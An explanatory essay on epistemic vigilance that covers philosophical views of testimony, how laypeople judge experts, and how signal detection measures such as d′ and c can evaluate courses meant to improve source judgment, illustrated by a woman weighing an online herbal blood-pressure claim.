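# Epistemic vigilance: how people judge whether a source can be trusted, and how that judgment is taught

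## What epistemic vigilance is

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental processes a person uses to check communicated information, and its source, for reasons to doubt. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) People need these processes because they find out very little for themselves. Someone knows her date of birth, the result of the last election and the name of the illness she had as a child because other people told her. Philosophers call such information testimony, whether it comes by speech, in print or on a screen. The people who supply it may be mistaken or may want to deceive her.

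Ruth takes tablets for high blood pressure. She comes across a post on her phone by a man who calls himself a doctor. He writes that a daily capsule of a herbal extract lowers blood pressure as well as prescription drugs do, without the side effects. The post links to a shop that sells the capsules. Ruth can't test the extract, so she has to decide how much to believe him.

Deception is a bigger problem for her than honest error. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, point out that other people are wrong no more often than we are and know things that we do not, so if competence were the only worry, it might make sense to rely on them blindly. But their interests can differ from ours. A hearer normally gains from a message only if it is true, while a speaker gains if it has the effect he wants, as the man with the capsules does when he makes a sale, whether or not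 his claims are true. In some settings, such as parents teaching their own children, nobody gains from misleading anyone, but people also talk to each other in many settings where someone could.

Sperber and his co-authors therefore claim that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for handling this risk, which probably evolved together with human communication. Their main argument is indirect. Communication is everywhere in human life despite the danger of deception, so people must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit from listening on average. People could still make large mistakes in particular settings, and a social media feed full of strangers selling capsules may well be one. Sperber and his co-authors propose a research programme more than they prove a claim, and they call several of their own assumptions rather speculative. Experiments are needed to find out how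 vigilant people are in practice.

### Judging the content and judging the source

A hearer can look for reasons to doubt a claim in its content or in its source. Sometimes the content alone is enough to judge the claim. A valid proof is convincing no matter who wrote it, and a man who says aloud "I am mute" refutes himself. But the hearer has to compare most claims with what she already believes, and she cannot search through all of her beliefs. Sperber and colleagues propose that she uses the few that come to mind anyway while she is working out what the speaker means. This check takes little extra effort, but it is imperfect because she will miss any conflict with a belief that does not come to mind.

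Suppose Ruth reads the post and remembers her own doctor telling her that no herbal remedy would replace her tablets. Her response depends on how much she trusts the man and how sure she is of her belief. If she doesn't trust him, she can ignore his claim. If she takes him for an authority and was never very sure of what she remembered, she may correct her own belief. If she is confident of both, she has to become less confident of one of them, and it is not obvious which. Judging the content then also means judging the source. The check is also only as reliable as the reader's existing beliefs, so someone with wrong ideas about medicine will find that some true claims conflict with them.

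A speaker who expects disbelief can offer an argument. Instead of relying on his title, the man might describe a clinical trial, so that Ruth accepts his conclusion because it follows from the evidence and not because he vouches for it. Sperber and his co-authors think the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments for listeners who will not take the speaker's word, and to examine the arguments that others offer. An argument reduces how much a hearer takes on trust, but seldom to zero. Ruth still has only the man's word that the trial took place and that the figures are right. Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, makes the same point about scholarly papers, in which authors argue for some claims and merely assert others, which readers have to take on trust.

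When she does rely on the source, two conditions matter. A reliable informant must be competent, meaning that they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that they intend to share it with this audience. A speaker can lack benevolence through indifference to the truth as well as through malice. An informant can easily meet one condition without the other. An aunt who forwards the post to Ruth out of concern means well but knows nothing about blood pressure, while a pharmacologist paid by the capsule maker knows a great deal but has a reason to slant it. Competence and benevolence also vary with the topic and the occasion. Sperber and his co-authors give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, though less so when she is selling one. Adjusting trust this finely takes effort, and people often settle for a general impression of the person.

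Doubts about a source can also lead a reader to examine the content more closely. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Beware of vested interests*, tested when people become vigilant towards a source's claim about scientific evidence. They found that vigilance improved reasoning about the evidence, but only for some people.

### Why vigilance is compatible with trust

Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as "the opposite of blind trust", which is different from distrust, though the two are easy to confuse. If Ruth were distrustful, she would reject the man's post, her own doctor's advice and the leaflet in the tablet box, all on the same grounds. A vigilant Ruth would look at all three and might well end up trusting her doctor more than before. She needs discernment, the ability to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, which a general readiness to doubt does not provide.

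Sperber and his co-authors compare epistemic vigilance to the way people walk down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but each still keeps track of where the others are heading, mostly without noticing, and pays closer attention when somebody lurches or looks aggressive. This low-level watching lets them walk at ease among strangers.

Sperber and his co-authors suggest that two processes may start together whenever someone speaks. One works out what the message would mean for the hearer if it were true, and the other assesses whether to trust it. To understand the post, Ruth has to consider what would follow if the capsules worked, for instance that she could give up her tablets. That takes tentative trust but does not commit her to believing the post. A rival view is that people believe by default and turn critical only when something prompts them to. The objection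 to this view is that a hearer who was not already watching would have no way to notice the prompt.

Levy defends a stronger kind of default trust, at least inside communities that work well. One of his cases is an anonymous Twitter account supposedly run by an anthropology professor. In 2020 the neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin announced that the professor had died of COVID-19, but McLaughlin had invented the professor. Some of the academics she fooled said afterwards that they should have known. Levy thinks they had behaved properly. If scholars set out to trust each other less, he argues, they would lose more knowledge than they now lose to the occasional fraud, and the added suspicion would most affect speakers from disadvantaged groups, whom listeners already doubt too readily. His argument applies only if the network is good at filtering out deception and fraud has not become so common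 that default trust does more harm than good. An academic field may meet these conditions, but it is much less clear that Ruth's feed does.

This disagreement rests on an old philosophical question about whether a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker or may believe him until something counts against him. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Miracles*, held that our confidence in witnesses comes from experience alone. Reports have usually matched the facts, so we expect them to match again, and we ought to believe them in proportion to that experience. He thought we should be suspicious of witnesses who contradict each other, who hesitate or protest too much, or who "have an interest" in what they affirm, as the man with the shop does. Philosophers now call this position reductionism. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains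 that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony, and that she must have no outstanding reason to think the testimony false. Reductionism rules out gullibility, such as believing a random blogger merely because she has no reason to doubt him. But it seems to rule out too much, because nobody has time to verify for herself that testimony in general is reliable. A more modest version requires only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, but a three-year-old has no such reasons for believing her parents, and a traveller has hardly any for believing the stranger who directs her to her hotel.

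Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, answered in a text reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid* that trust has to come first. Past experience alone cannot assure a child that people will keep using words in the same sense tomorrow, and without that assurance she could not learn language or learn anything through it. Reid held that God had given humans two matching dispositions, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others tell them. He called the second the principle of credulity, and thought it unlimited in children until they encounter deceit. He observed that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. His successors, the non-reductionists, hold that a hearer has a right to believe what she is told unless she has a reason not to. Their critics object that it still seems foolish to believe the random blogger. Some non-reductionists reply that the hearer must also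 look out for reasons to doubt, which comes close to requiring vigilance. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker has proposed requiring positive reasons for belief from adults but not from small children. In Ruth's case the two camps would probably agree, because the link to the shop is a reason for doubt on any view, but they would disagree about the same post without the link.

### Why laypeople have to ask whom to believe

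To settle the question on the content alone, Ruth would need some pharmacology, enough statistics to read a clinical trial, and the trial itself. Few people have all that, and those who do lack the equivalent for engineering or tax law. Societies divide cognitive labour, so each person knows a few things well and depends on others for the rest. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) describe how laypeople who cannot assess whether a scientific claim is true can still ask whom to believe.

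Part of the reason is that scientific knowledge is both complex and uncertain, according to *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information* (Hendriks, Mayweg-Paus and colleagues, 2020). To understand fully how the coronavirus spreads, a person needs virology, epidemiology, and the biology and chemistry behind them. To decide whether schools should reopen, she needs educational research as well. Measurements are imprecise and experts disagree, and people who want to discredit a finding can use that. The internet adds to the difficulty because much of what appears there never went through an editor, and good and bad sources are mixed together. For example, someone hostile to science may embed an interview with a real scientist in his own post.

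Experts are in the same position outside their speciality, and often within it. Levy notes that the paper reporting the detection of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have verified what all the others contributed. A scientist who did nothing but check the work she relies on would get through a tiny fraction of it. Some scientific models have changed so much over the years that no single person can now verify them. A teacher who tells pupils to check everything for themselves is therefore asking them to do what professional researchers cannot.

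Institutions also help people judge sources. Sperber and colleagues count medical licences, university degrees, cross-examination in court and peer review (the vetting of papers by other specialists) as organised forms of vigilance. These can be inadequate or corrupt, but they give outsiders evidence that is easy to use. Ruth cannot evaluate the extract, but she can find out whether the man is licensed to practise medicine and in what field. His popularity is a poorer guide. If 40,000 people have shared the post and all of them relied on his word, the shares give Ruth no further evidence that he is right. Reputations often grow in the same way, as people accept them because others have.

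In 2015, Hendriks and colleagues published the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, which measures how laypeople judge experts they meet online. In the finished version, a reader rates an expert on 14 pairs of opposite adjectives, each on a seven-point scale. In the first study, 237 people, most of them young and well educated, read an invented blog entry in which a researcher described his own experiment on a fictitious drug for improving mental performance. A factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together, sorted their ratings into three groups.

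| Dimension | Some of the ratings in it | What Ruth would ask about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | competent, experienced, qualified | Does he know about blood pressure? |
| Integrity | honest, sincere, fair | Does he report the evidence straight? |
| Benevolence | moral, responsible, considerate | Does he care what happens to his readers? |

The same three dimensions fitted the answers of a second sample of 345 people. In a further experiment with 137 people, ratings on all three changed when the team varied what readers learned about the source.

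Expertise is what Sperber and his co-authors call competence. They use "benevolence" to mean the intention to share genuine information. The inventory splits that meaning between integrity and benevolence, which it defines more broadly as goodwill towards other people and society. Readers who rated an expert high on integrity tended to rate the expert high on benevolence too, with a correlation of 0.63 in the first study (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation between expertise and benevolence was weaker, at 0.37, and fell to 0.16 after the team controlled for integrity. A teacher who used the inventory in a classroom would learn how trustworthy an expert seems to readers but not whether they are right, since a convincing fraud would also score well on all three dimensions.

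### The receiver's own biases

Ruth might ask all the right questions about the claim and the man and still go wrong, because she wants the capsules to work. Her tablets make her dizzy, and her sister trusts herbal remedies. Bielik and Krell (2025), in *Developing and evaluating the extended epistemic vigilance framework*, add the receiver to the claim and the source as a third object of evaluation. In a position paper later the same year, *Third-hand evaluation of science-related information*, Bielik and Krell (2025) call judging the quality of the claim first-hand evaluation and judging the credibility of the source second-hand evaluation. Third-hand evaluation examines how the receiver's own biases, experiences and perceptions affect her judgment of both. They argue that science teaching has long dealt with claims and more recently with sources, but has neglected the person judging them.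 Ruth could practise third-hand evaluation simply by asking whether she would have questioned the post more if it had told her to double her dose.

The evidence so far is thin. In an exploratory pilot, Bielik and Krell used their framework to classify what biology graduate students attended to before and after a course in critical thinking. After the course, the students paid more attention to the reliability of the source and the references behind the claim. They showed less awareness of whether the claim was one-sided, of its context, and of the biases and emotions that might affect the person receiving it. Both changes were small but statistically significant, and the pilot cannot establish why either occurred. The results raise the possibility that students can get better at scrutinising other people while becoming less attentive to themselves. To find out whether this was happening to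 its own pupils, a school would need a way to measure third-hand evaluation, which Bielik and Krell say science education has yet to develop.

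## Setting the goal and measuring whether it is met

A school or health service that wants people like Ruth to judge sources better has to decide what counts as better. Believing fewer false things is a poor goal, because the easiest way to reach it is to believe less of everything, which would make Ruth more distrustful but no more vigilant. Many studies nevertheless use this goal, counting a course as a success if it lowers participants' belief in the false claims they are shown.

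Researchers who test people only on false items can't tell someone who sees through false claims from someone who distrusts the news in general, as Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*. They also miss the harm of rejecting true claims, which often amounts to holding a false belief. Someone who doesn't believe reports that a vaccine works may well believe that it doesn't. True news is also far more common than false news, so a course that makes people slightly more suspicious of everything will mostly lead them to reject true claims. There is some evidence that this happens. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) report that interventions lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones.

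Guay and colleagues recommend showing people a mix of true and false items and using discernment as the main outcome. In its simplest version, this is the average rating of the true items minus the average rating of the false ones. They then look at the two averages separately, because courses can produce the same discernment in different ways. One course might raise belief in all the items, but more for the true ones, while another lowers belief in all of them, but more for the false ones.

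### Separating discernment from response bias

Signal detection theory measures discernment and response bias separately. It sorts each judgment into one of four outcomes. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* sets out the standard names for these outcomes when people judge true and false information, and the names apply easily to sources too. Trusting a reliable source is a hit, and distrusting it is a miss. Trusting an unreliable source is a false alarm, and distrusting it is a correct rejection. Only the hit rate and the false alarm rate are needed, because the other two rates can be calculated from them.

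The theory assumes that every source gives the reader some impression of trustworthiness, strong or weak. Reliable sources give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and a slick fraud can look better than a dull but honest agency. The reader trusts whatever falls above some threshold. Two formulas recover the overlap and the threshold from the two trust rates:

d′ = z(trust rate for reliable sources) − z(trust rate for unreliable sources)

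c = −½ × [z(trust rate for reliable sources) + z(trust rate for unreliable sources)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 per cent gives 0, 80 per cent gives 0.84, and 25 per cent gives −0.67. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that the two kinds of source make. It is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. The second, c, measures response bias by the position of the threshold. It is negative for someone who leans towards trusting sources and positive for someone who leans towards distrusting them.

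Take an invented class that judges 20 reliable and 20 unreliable sources, then takes one of two courses and judges a similar set.

| | Reliable sources trusted (of 20) | Unreliable sources trusted (of 20) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16 | 10 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| After course A | 11 | 5 | 0.80 | +0.27 |
| After course B | 17 | 6 | 1.56 | −0.26 |

Before training, the class trusts 80 per cent of the reliable sources and 50 per cent of the unreliable ones, so d′ is 0.84 and c is −0.42. Course A halves the number of unreliable sources that the class trusts, but it also reduces the number of trusted reliable sources from 16 to 11, and d′ hardly changes. The pupils have raised their threshold for trust, which moves c from negative to positive, but they are no better at telling the two kinds of source apart. Course B nearly doubles d′, and the pupils still lean slightly towards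 trust. However, the class trusts one more unreliable source after course B than after course A, so a test with only unreliable sources would make course A look better.

Discernment and bias also vary separately in real data. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022), Sultan, Tump and colleagues found that time pressure lowered people's accuracy in judging news headlines from 72.7 to 69.6 per cent and their estimated discernment from 1.44 to 1.17, but did not change their tendency to call headlines true. A tight time limit on a classroom test could therefore make pupils look less discerning than they are.

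The percentage of claims people judge correctly doesn't show whether they are bad at telling true claims from false ones or accept too many of both. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses this percentage as the score in its Truth Quest survey. People who trusted news on social media a lot scored 54 per cent on average, against 62 per cent for those who trusted it little or not at all. Either problem could explain the first group's lower score, and each would call for a different course.

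Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2024), in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, add a third quantity, myside bias, which is the tendency to set a lower threshold for claims that fit one's existing views. They measure it as the difference between c for claims that fit a person's views and c for claims that conflict with them. Ruth, who wants the capsules to work, might have a low threshold for praise of herbal remedies and a high one for praise of drugs. Her overall c could then be close to zero, which would hide the difference between the two thresholds.

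Gawronski and colleagues disagree with Guay and colleagues about how much weight to put on discernment. Gawronski and colleagues accept that no course should reduce it. But if a group already discerns well and its main problem is myside bias, they think a course should work on the bias, and that it can succeed without raising discernment (d′). They advise finding out which problem people have before designing a course. A school would therefore give the test before choosing a course as well as after teaching it.

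Both measures need a reasonable number of items. A pupil who judges 20 sources of each kind and gets a d′ of 0.84 could plausibly have a true value anywhere from about 0 to 1.7, so a test of this length is better for comparing classes than for grading individuals. The formulas also fail when a pupil trusts all or none of the sources of one kind, because z is then infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding half an item to each of the four counts.

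### How common unreliable sources are, and how much harm they do

A c of zero means that someone makes both kinds of error at the same rate, but this is not always the best threshold. The class test had equal numbers of reliable and unreliable sources, and most people meet a different mix. Suppose that over a year the pupils meet 1,000 sources, of which 50 are unreliable. At their original rates, they would trust 25 of the unreliable sources and 760 of the 950 reliable ones. After course A, they would trust about 12 fewer unreliable sources but also about 238 fewer reliable ones. After course B, they would trust 10 fewer unreliable sources and about 48 more reliable ones.

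The figure of 50 in 1,000 roughly matches an estimate in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022). Acerbi, Altay and Mercier estimated from studies of online news in the United States and Europe that about 5 per cent of the news people consume comes from outlets known for false, deceptive or very partisan stories. They then simulated 1,000 news readers who accepted 60 per cent of reliable news and 30 per cent of misinformation, rates based on experiments. Their score for the whole system was the number of reliable items accepted minus the number of unreliable ones accepted, as a percentage of all news.

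On average, these readers score 57 − 1.5, or 55.5. If they stopped accepting any misinformation, the score would rise by 1.5 points. Acerbi and colleagues report that raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point, from 60 to 61 per cent, would do as much good. Working from the averages, the increase needed is closer to 1.6 percentage points, but their argument still holds. A very small gain in trust in good sources improves the score as much as ending all acceptance of misinformation, which no course is likely to achieve. The conclusion also held when they assumed that accepting misinformation makes people trust reliable news less. They think additional effort would do more good if it went into helping people accept reliable information, but they don't recommend giving up the fight against misinformation, since that fight may be partly why misinformation is rare.

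Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that the 5 per cent figure may not hold outside richer countries, and that it covers news outlets but not people's own posts, group chats or memes. It would therefore exclude the post about the capsules. Ruth's feed may contain a much larger share of unreliable health advice than her newspaper does.

A more serious objection is that the score gives every item equal weight. If Ruth accepts a false story about a celebrity, it does little harm, but if she accepts the post and stops taking her tablets, she could have a stroke. Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out extremely damaging items. They reply that for each very harmful falsehood there could be an equally valuable truth that counters it, and that much dangerous-looking misinformation seems to have had minimal effects. The first reply works only if the truth reaches the same person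 in time. Ruth can check the post against her doctor's advice, but someone without a doctor may have no such advice.

Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023), in *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, imagine a source that is right 90 per cent of the time and spreads falsehoods about a minority group the other 10 per cent. A campaign to raise trust in this source would do well if judged by counting people's true and false beliefs, but it could lead to discrimination and violence. Tay and colleagues do not reject building trust, but they want people to learn which sources are credible on which topics, and institutions to become more trustworthy at the same time.

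The disagreement is partly about quantities, which a programme can calculate. Course A loses 19 warranted trusts for every false one it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if a false trust does, on average, more than 19 times as much harm as a warranted trust does good. That is hard to believe about news in general, but easier to believe about people selling cures online, where the harm can be great and unreliable sources may be common. If half of the sources were unreliable, course A would lose only one warranted trust for each false one it prevented, and a stricter threshold might be sensible. Guay and colleagues advise researchers to state how they weigh the two errors before they run a study, so that nobody can choose the weights afterwards to suit the result. Course B is better than the untrained class whatever the weights, because it reduces both kinds of error.

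### Choosing the items

The test needs both reliable and unreliable sources, preferably in equal numbers and with enough of each. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) describes a test for an online game that used seven fake posts and only two true ones. If the invented class took a test with that mix and its teacher counted correct answers, course A would seem to raise the score from 57 to 71 per cent. On the balanced test, the score stays at 65 per cent. In the proportions of the 1,000 sources, it falls from 79 to 56 per cent. The pupils' judgments are the same in all three calculations, so the results differ only because of the mix of items.

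If a test includes only manipulative items or only honest ones, its result can't be interpreted. Higham and colleagues discuss a study in which people watched a short video about a manipulative technique, such as the false choice between two options, and then had to identify the technique in a statement. Viewers did better than people who had not seen the video. But every statement was manipulative, so the researchers could not tell whether viewers had also begun to see manipulation in honest writing.

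In a balanced test, half the sources are unreliable, which is a higher proportion than almost anyone meets outside the laboratory. Pupils who notice this may become more suspicious than usual, so their c on the test is a poor guide to how trusting they are in ordinary life. It is safer to compare c between groups that took the same test, and then work out the consequences for realistic proportions, as with the 1,000 sources above.

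The items should also vary in whether pupils would like them to be true. If every unreliable source in a test promotes views the class already dislikes, pupils can score well by following their prejudices, and the teacher would not see their myside bias. Gawronski and colleagues therefore recommend including true and false items on both sides.

Finally, pupils must be able to find some evidence against each unreliable source in the test. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that a reader should be held responsible for how she uses the evidence she has, not for whether the claim turns out to be true. By that standard, a pupil who trusts a source she had no reason to doubt has judged well even if it was wrong, while trusting a source because it sounded confident is bad judgment even if it was right. A test that used only flawless forgeries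 would measure luck or subject knowledge more than vigilance.

### Ratings, intentions and behaviour

Many tests ask for a rating, for example from 1 (unreliable) to 7 (reliable), and compare averages. But people can change how they use a scale without changing their minds. Higham gives an example from his own marking in a paper he co-wrote. In Canada, the average essay got about 70 per cent. When he moved to Britain, where 70 is a first-class mark, he had to lower his marks to an average of about 62, even though he thought no less of the essays.

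Subtracting one average from another does not remove this problem. Higham and colleagues calculated this difference for three imaginary groups with the same discernment, set at one standard deviation between true and fake news. The difference was 0.997 for a group that spread its ratings over the whole scale, 1.184 for a group that was stricter about giving high ratings, and 2.180 for a group that used mostly 1s and 7s. A course that only made pupils more decisive could therefore seem to have doubled their discernment. This problem is part of a dispute over whether inoculation games work.

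As a remedy, Higham and colleagues propose using only the order of the ratings. The analyst treats each point on the scale in turn as the threshold for trust, calculates the hit rate and false alarm rate at that threshold, and plots one against the other to produce a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment. Across the three imaginary groups, this area varied by only 0.019.

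A simpler solution is to ask a yes-or-no question or use a scale with no midpoint. A midpoint can cause problems when ratings have to be converted into two categories, as they were in *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pools data from many trials of training given before people meet misinformation. On scales with an odd number of points, the analysis treated the middle rating as missing and excluded participants with missing values. Overall attrition in the pooled data was 27.68 per cent. People who choose the middle may well be the most cautious, in which case excluding them could distort the estimate of response bias.

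The wording of the question matters as much as the scale. Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which American Democrats and Republicans saw true and false political information. When asked whether each item was true, participants were good at telling true items from false ones. When asked whether they would share it, their answers separated true from false no better than chance, even though they were much more reluctant to share an item than to call it true. A course could therefore improve people's judgments of truth without changing what they say they would share.

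Both questions still ask people to report on themselves. Tay and colleagues think questionnaires are not enough and evaluators should look for effects beyond the beliefs a course targets. For a course that corrects teenagers' false beliefs about mental illness, they would also examine stigma, pupils' own mental health and their school performance. Behaviour is harder to record and can also be ambiguous. If Ruth doesn't buy the capsules, she may have judged the seller well or just found them too expensive.

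### Prompted and unprompted checking

Almost any test that asks "Can you trust this source?" prompts pupils to check it, and they don't get that prompt when they read on their phones. Kubsch calls what these tests measure "checking on cue" and counts the tasks that Bielik and Krell use among them. A pupil may criticise a source expertly in class and then believe the next confident answer she meets. Questionnaires about habits don't solve the problem, because people who fail to check a claim usually don't notice and so can't report it later.

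Kubsch's alternative is to hide the test inside ordinary work. Pupils do a science task with an AI system as a partner and are not asked to judge its answers. The researcher decides in advance which answers will contain errors, then records how many of the errors and how many of the correct answers the pupils challenge. Together, these counts measure discernment and response bias. Each error contradicts something the pupil has already shown she knows, so if she misses it, ignorance can't be the reason. The researcher can also check whether the error reappears in the pupil's own later explanations.

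Kubsch has not yet built this test. It would need an accurate record of what each pupil knows. Pupils may also realise after a few errors that somebody is watching whether they check, which would prompt them to do so. A teacher who wants a simpler test could include one unreliable source in the readings for an ordinary essay and see who uses it. She would also need to look at how pupils treat the reliable readings, and to tell pupils afterwards about the unreliable one.

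### Closed sets and the open web

A closed test gives every pupil the same screenshots or printed pages. It is quick to mark and can include enough items to calculate d′. But pupils can judge only the material they are given. If the best way to assess the man with the capsules is to leave his page and look up his medical licence, a pupil who would have done that gets no credit for it. Another pupil may guess correctly from the look of the page.

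Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, gave 3,446 American high school students six tasks and a live internet connection. The students answered in their own words, so markers could look at their reasoning as well as their verdicts. This format is closer to what people do at home, but six tasks are too few for a useful d′ for each student. Distrustful students will also do well on any task that mostly rewards suspicion. Search results change too, so a class tested in January and again in June may find the second test easier or harder for that reason. A school with time for both could use a long closed test to measure discernment and a few open tasks to see how students reach their judgments.

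### Comparison groups and delayed tests

A class that improves between two tests may have learned from the course, from the first test or from something in the news. A comparison group that takes both tests without the course helps separate these explanations, especially if students are assigned to the groups at random. The comparison group's activity between the tests also matters. Among the trials in the pooled analysis of prebunking, the comparison group in one saw no information, in another it was offered material about health and fitness, and in a third it was given a task structured very much like the training.

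If the control group does nothing (a passive control), the trained group may score higher partly because its members spent time on a task or guessed what the researchers hope to find. An active control, which does something else for the same length of time, removes much of this advantage. It can also make a useful course look weak if the other activity makes people think about accuracy. Two courses with the same measured effect may therefore differ in value if one was compared with an active control and the other with a passive one.

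Most schools want an effect that outlasts the lesson, so they need a delayed test. But testing people right after the lesson can raise their scores on the delayed test. In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) showed people a video designed to help them resist manipulation and tested them 48 hours later on telling untrustworthy social media posts from neutral ones. Participants who had also taken a test straight after the video were 0.416 standard deviations ahead of the control group, while those who had not were ahead by only 0.010. A second experiment, with a game instead of a video, gave very similar results and suggested that the immediate test had strengthened people's memory of the lesson.

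When a study tests everyone right after a course and again later, the first test also serves as practice, so the later scores reflect both the course and that practice. A school that adopts the course without the first test may see much smaller gains than the study reported. To measure how much the first test contributes, the school can give it to a randomly chosen half of the class, give the delayed test to everyone, and compare the two halves' delayed scores.

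## How adults judge sources before any training

Adults have been deciding whom to believe since they learned to talk, and what a course on judging sources should change depends on how they do it now. If they believe whatever they understand, they need to learn to doubt. But if they already check what they read and go wrong mostly by rejecting good information, teaching them more doubt would do harm. Psychologists have run experiments in support of both views.

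### Whether understanding a statement means believing it

In the seventeenth century, Descartes held that a person can understand a statement first and decide afterwards whether to believe it. Spinoza held that understanding a statement already includes believing it, so a person can reject it only in a second step. If that step takes effort, people who are interrupted should go on believing statements they have been told are false. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested this in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* by showing people true and false statements and interrupting them on some trials. The interruptions made people more likely to take false statements for true, as Spinoza's account predicts.

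In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) tested whether this carried over to decisions about other people. According to Marsh and Yang (2017), participants read crime reports in which they knew that true statements appeared in black and false ones in red. In one report the false statements made the crime seem worse ("The robber had a gun"), and in the other they made it seem less serious. While reading, half of the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in strings of numbers crawling past. Everyone then recommended a prison sentence.

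Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* describes an experiment in which participants recommended prison sentences after receiving false information about a crime. Those who could concentrate recommended an average of 7.03 years if the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 years if they excused it. Those distracted by a second task recommended 5.83 years after the false excuses and nearly twice as long after the false accusations. Gilbert and his colleagues found a similar result in another experiment, which used time pressure instead of a second task and false information about a college student instead of a criminal.

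The distracted participants acted as though the false statements were true, but they may not have believed them while reading. To discount a statement, they had to remember that it was red, and someone hunting for fives could easily remember the sentence but forget its colour. She might then assume it was true because most of what people write in reports is true. The mistake would then come from poor memory and a reasonable guess, not from the way people understand language. The colour was also the only sign that a statement was false, because nothing the participants already knew could tell them whether this robber had a gun. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a false statement contradicts something the reader knows.

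Research on repetition raises a similar problem. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, but this could be because familiar statements are easier to take in. *Illusory implications* (2025) proposes a way to separate ease from belief. If reading a statement makes people believe it, they should also rate conflicting statements as less true, which ease of reading can't readily explain. The paper concludes that passing exposure to an idea can induce belief, which partly supports Spinoza but doesn't show that all understanding involves belief.

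### Automatic checking against what one knows

The psychologist Tobias Richter and his colleagues tested people on statements they could check from memory, using the epistemic Stroop task, which Abendroth and Richter (2026) describe in *More than true or false*. Participants read a simple statement one word at a time and then said whether the last word was spelled correctly, so the statement's truth didn't affect the right answer. They took longer to answer "yes" to a correctly spelled word if it completed a false statement. They had apparently noticed that the statement was false, although nobody had asked them to check it.

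Other researchers found the same with opinions. They asked people whether sentences such as "The Internet has made people more isolated" were grammatical, and people said "yes" faster when they agreed with the sentence.

These results count against the idea that people examine a statement only after believing it, and only if they have attention to spare. Spinoza could still be partly right, since readers might believe a false statement for a fraction of a second before noticing that it conflicts with what they know. In practice, it matters more whether they notice at all. Both sets of experiments make sense if people quickly check statements about things they know well but have little protection when they know nothing relevant. Ruth knows nothing about the herbal extract, so for her the claim that it lowers blood pressure is much like the claim that the robber had a gun.

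Even people with the relevant knowledge don't always use it. In an experiment that Abendroth and Richter describe, participants answered simple questions such as "What is the largest ocean in the world?" Two weeks later they read stories containing plausible errors about the same facts, then answered the questions again. Some gave the wrong answer from the story to questions they had originally got right.

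Another weakness of automatic checking is that people check claims against their opinions as well as their knowledge. Abendroth and Richter asked 73 German university students for their views on 14 disputed topics, such as cannabis legalisation and vegan diets for children. The students then judged 56 claims about these topics as true or false. The last two columns of the table show discernment (d′) and response bias (c), calculated from the pooled percentages.

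| How the claim related to the student's view | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted it | 86% | 56% | 0.93 | −0.62 |
| Conflicted with it | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Student had no view | 66% | 47% | 0.49 | −0.17 |

The students could tell true claims from false ones to some extent in all three cases. But they accepted more than half of the false claims that fitted their views and rejected 42 per cent of the true claims that didn't. The difference of 0.68 between the first two values of c is a large myside bias.

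Abendroth and Richter then gave the epistemic Stroop task to 84 people, using claims of this kind. False claims that conflicted with people's views slowed their responses. For claims that fitted people's views, the researchers found no significant difference between true and false ones. A further experiment with 226 people gave the same results after controlling for how much each person knew. The quick check therefore seems to work worst on falsehoods a person would like to believe. Ruth would like the capsules to work, so her quick check may miss a false claim that they do.

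### How well people detect lies

In conversation, people can also watch and listen for signs of lying, but the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that they seldom do. According to his truth-default theory, people assume others are being honest unless something makes them suspicious.

In a typical lie-detection experiment, participants watch videos of strangers and judge which ones are lying. A review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij, cited in the philosopher Kourken Michaelian's *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), found an average accuracy of 54.25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A large meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo in 2006 also found that people are poor lie detectors.

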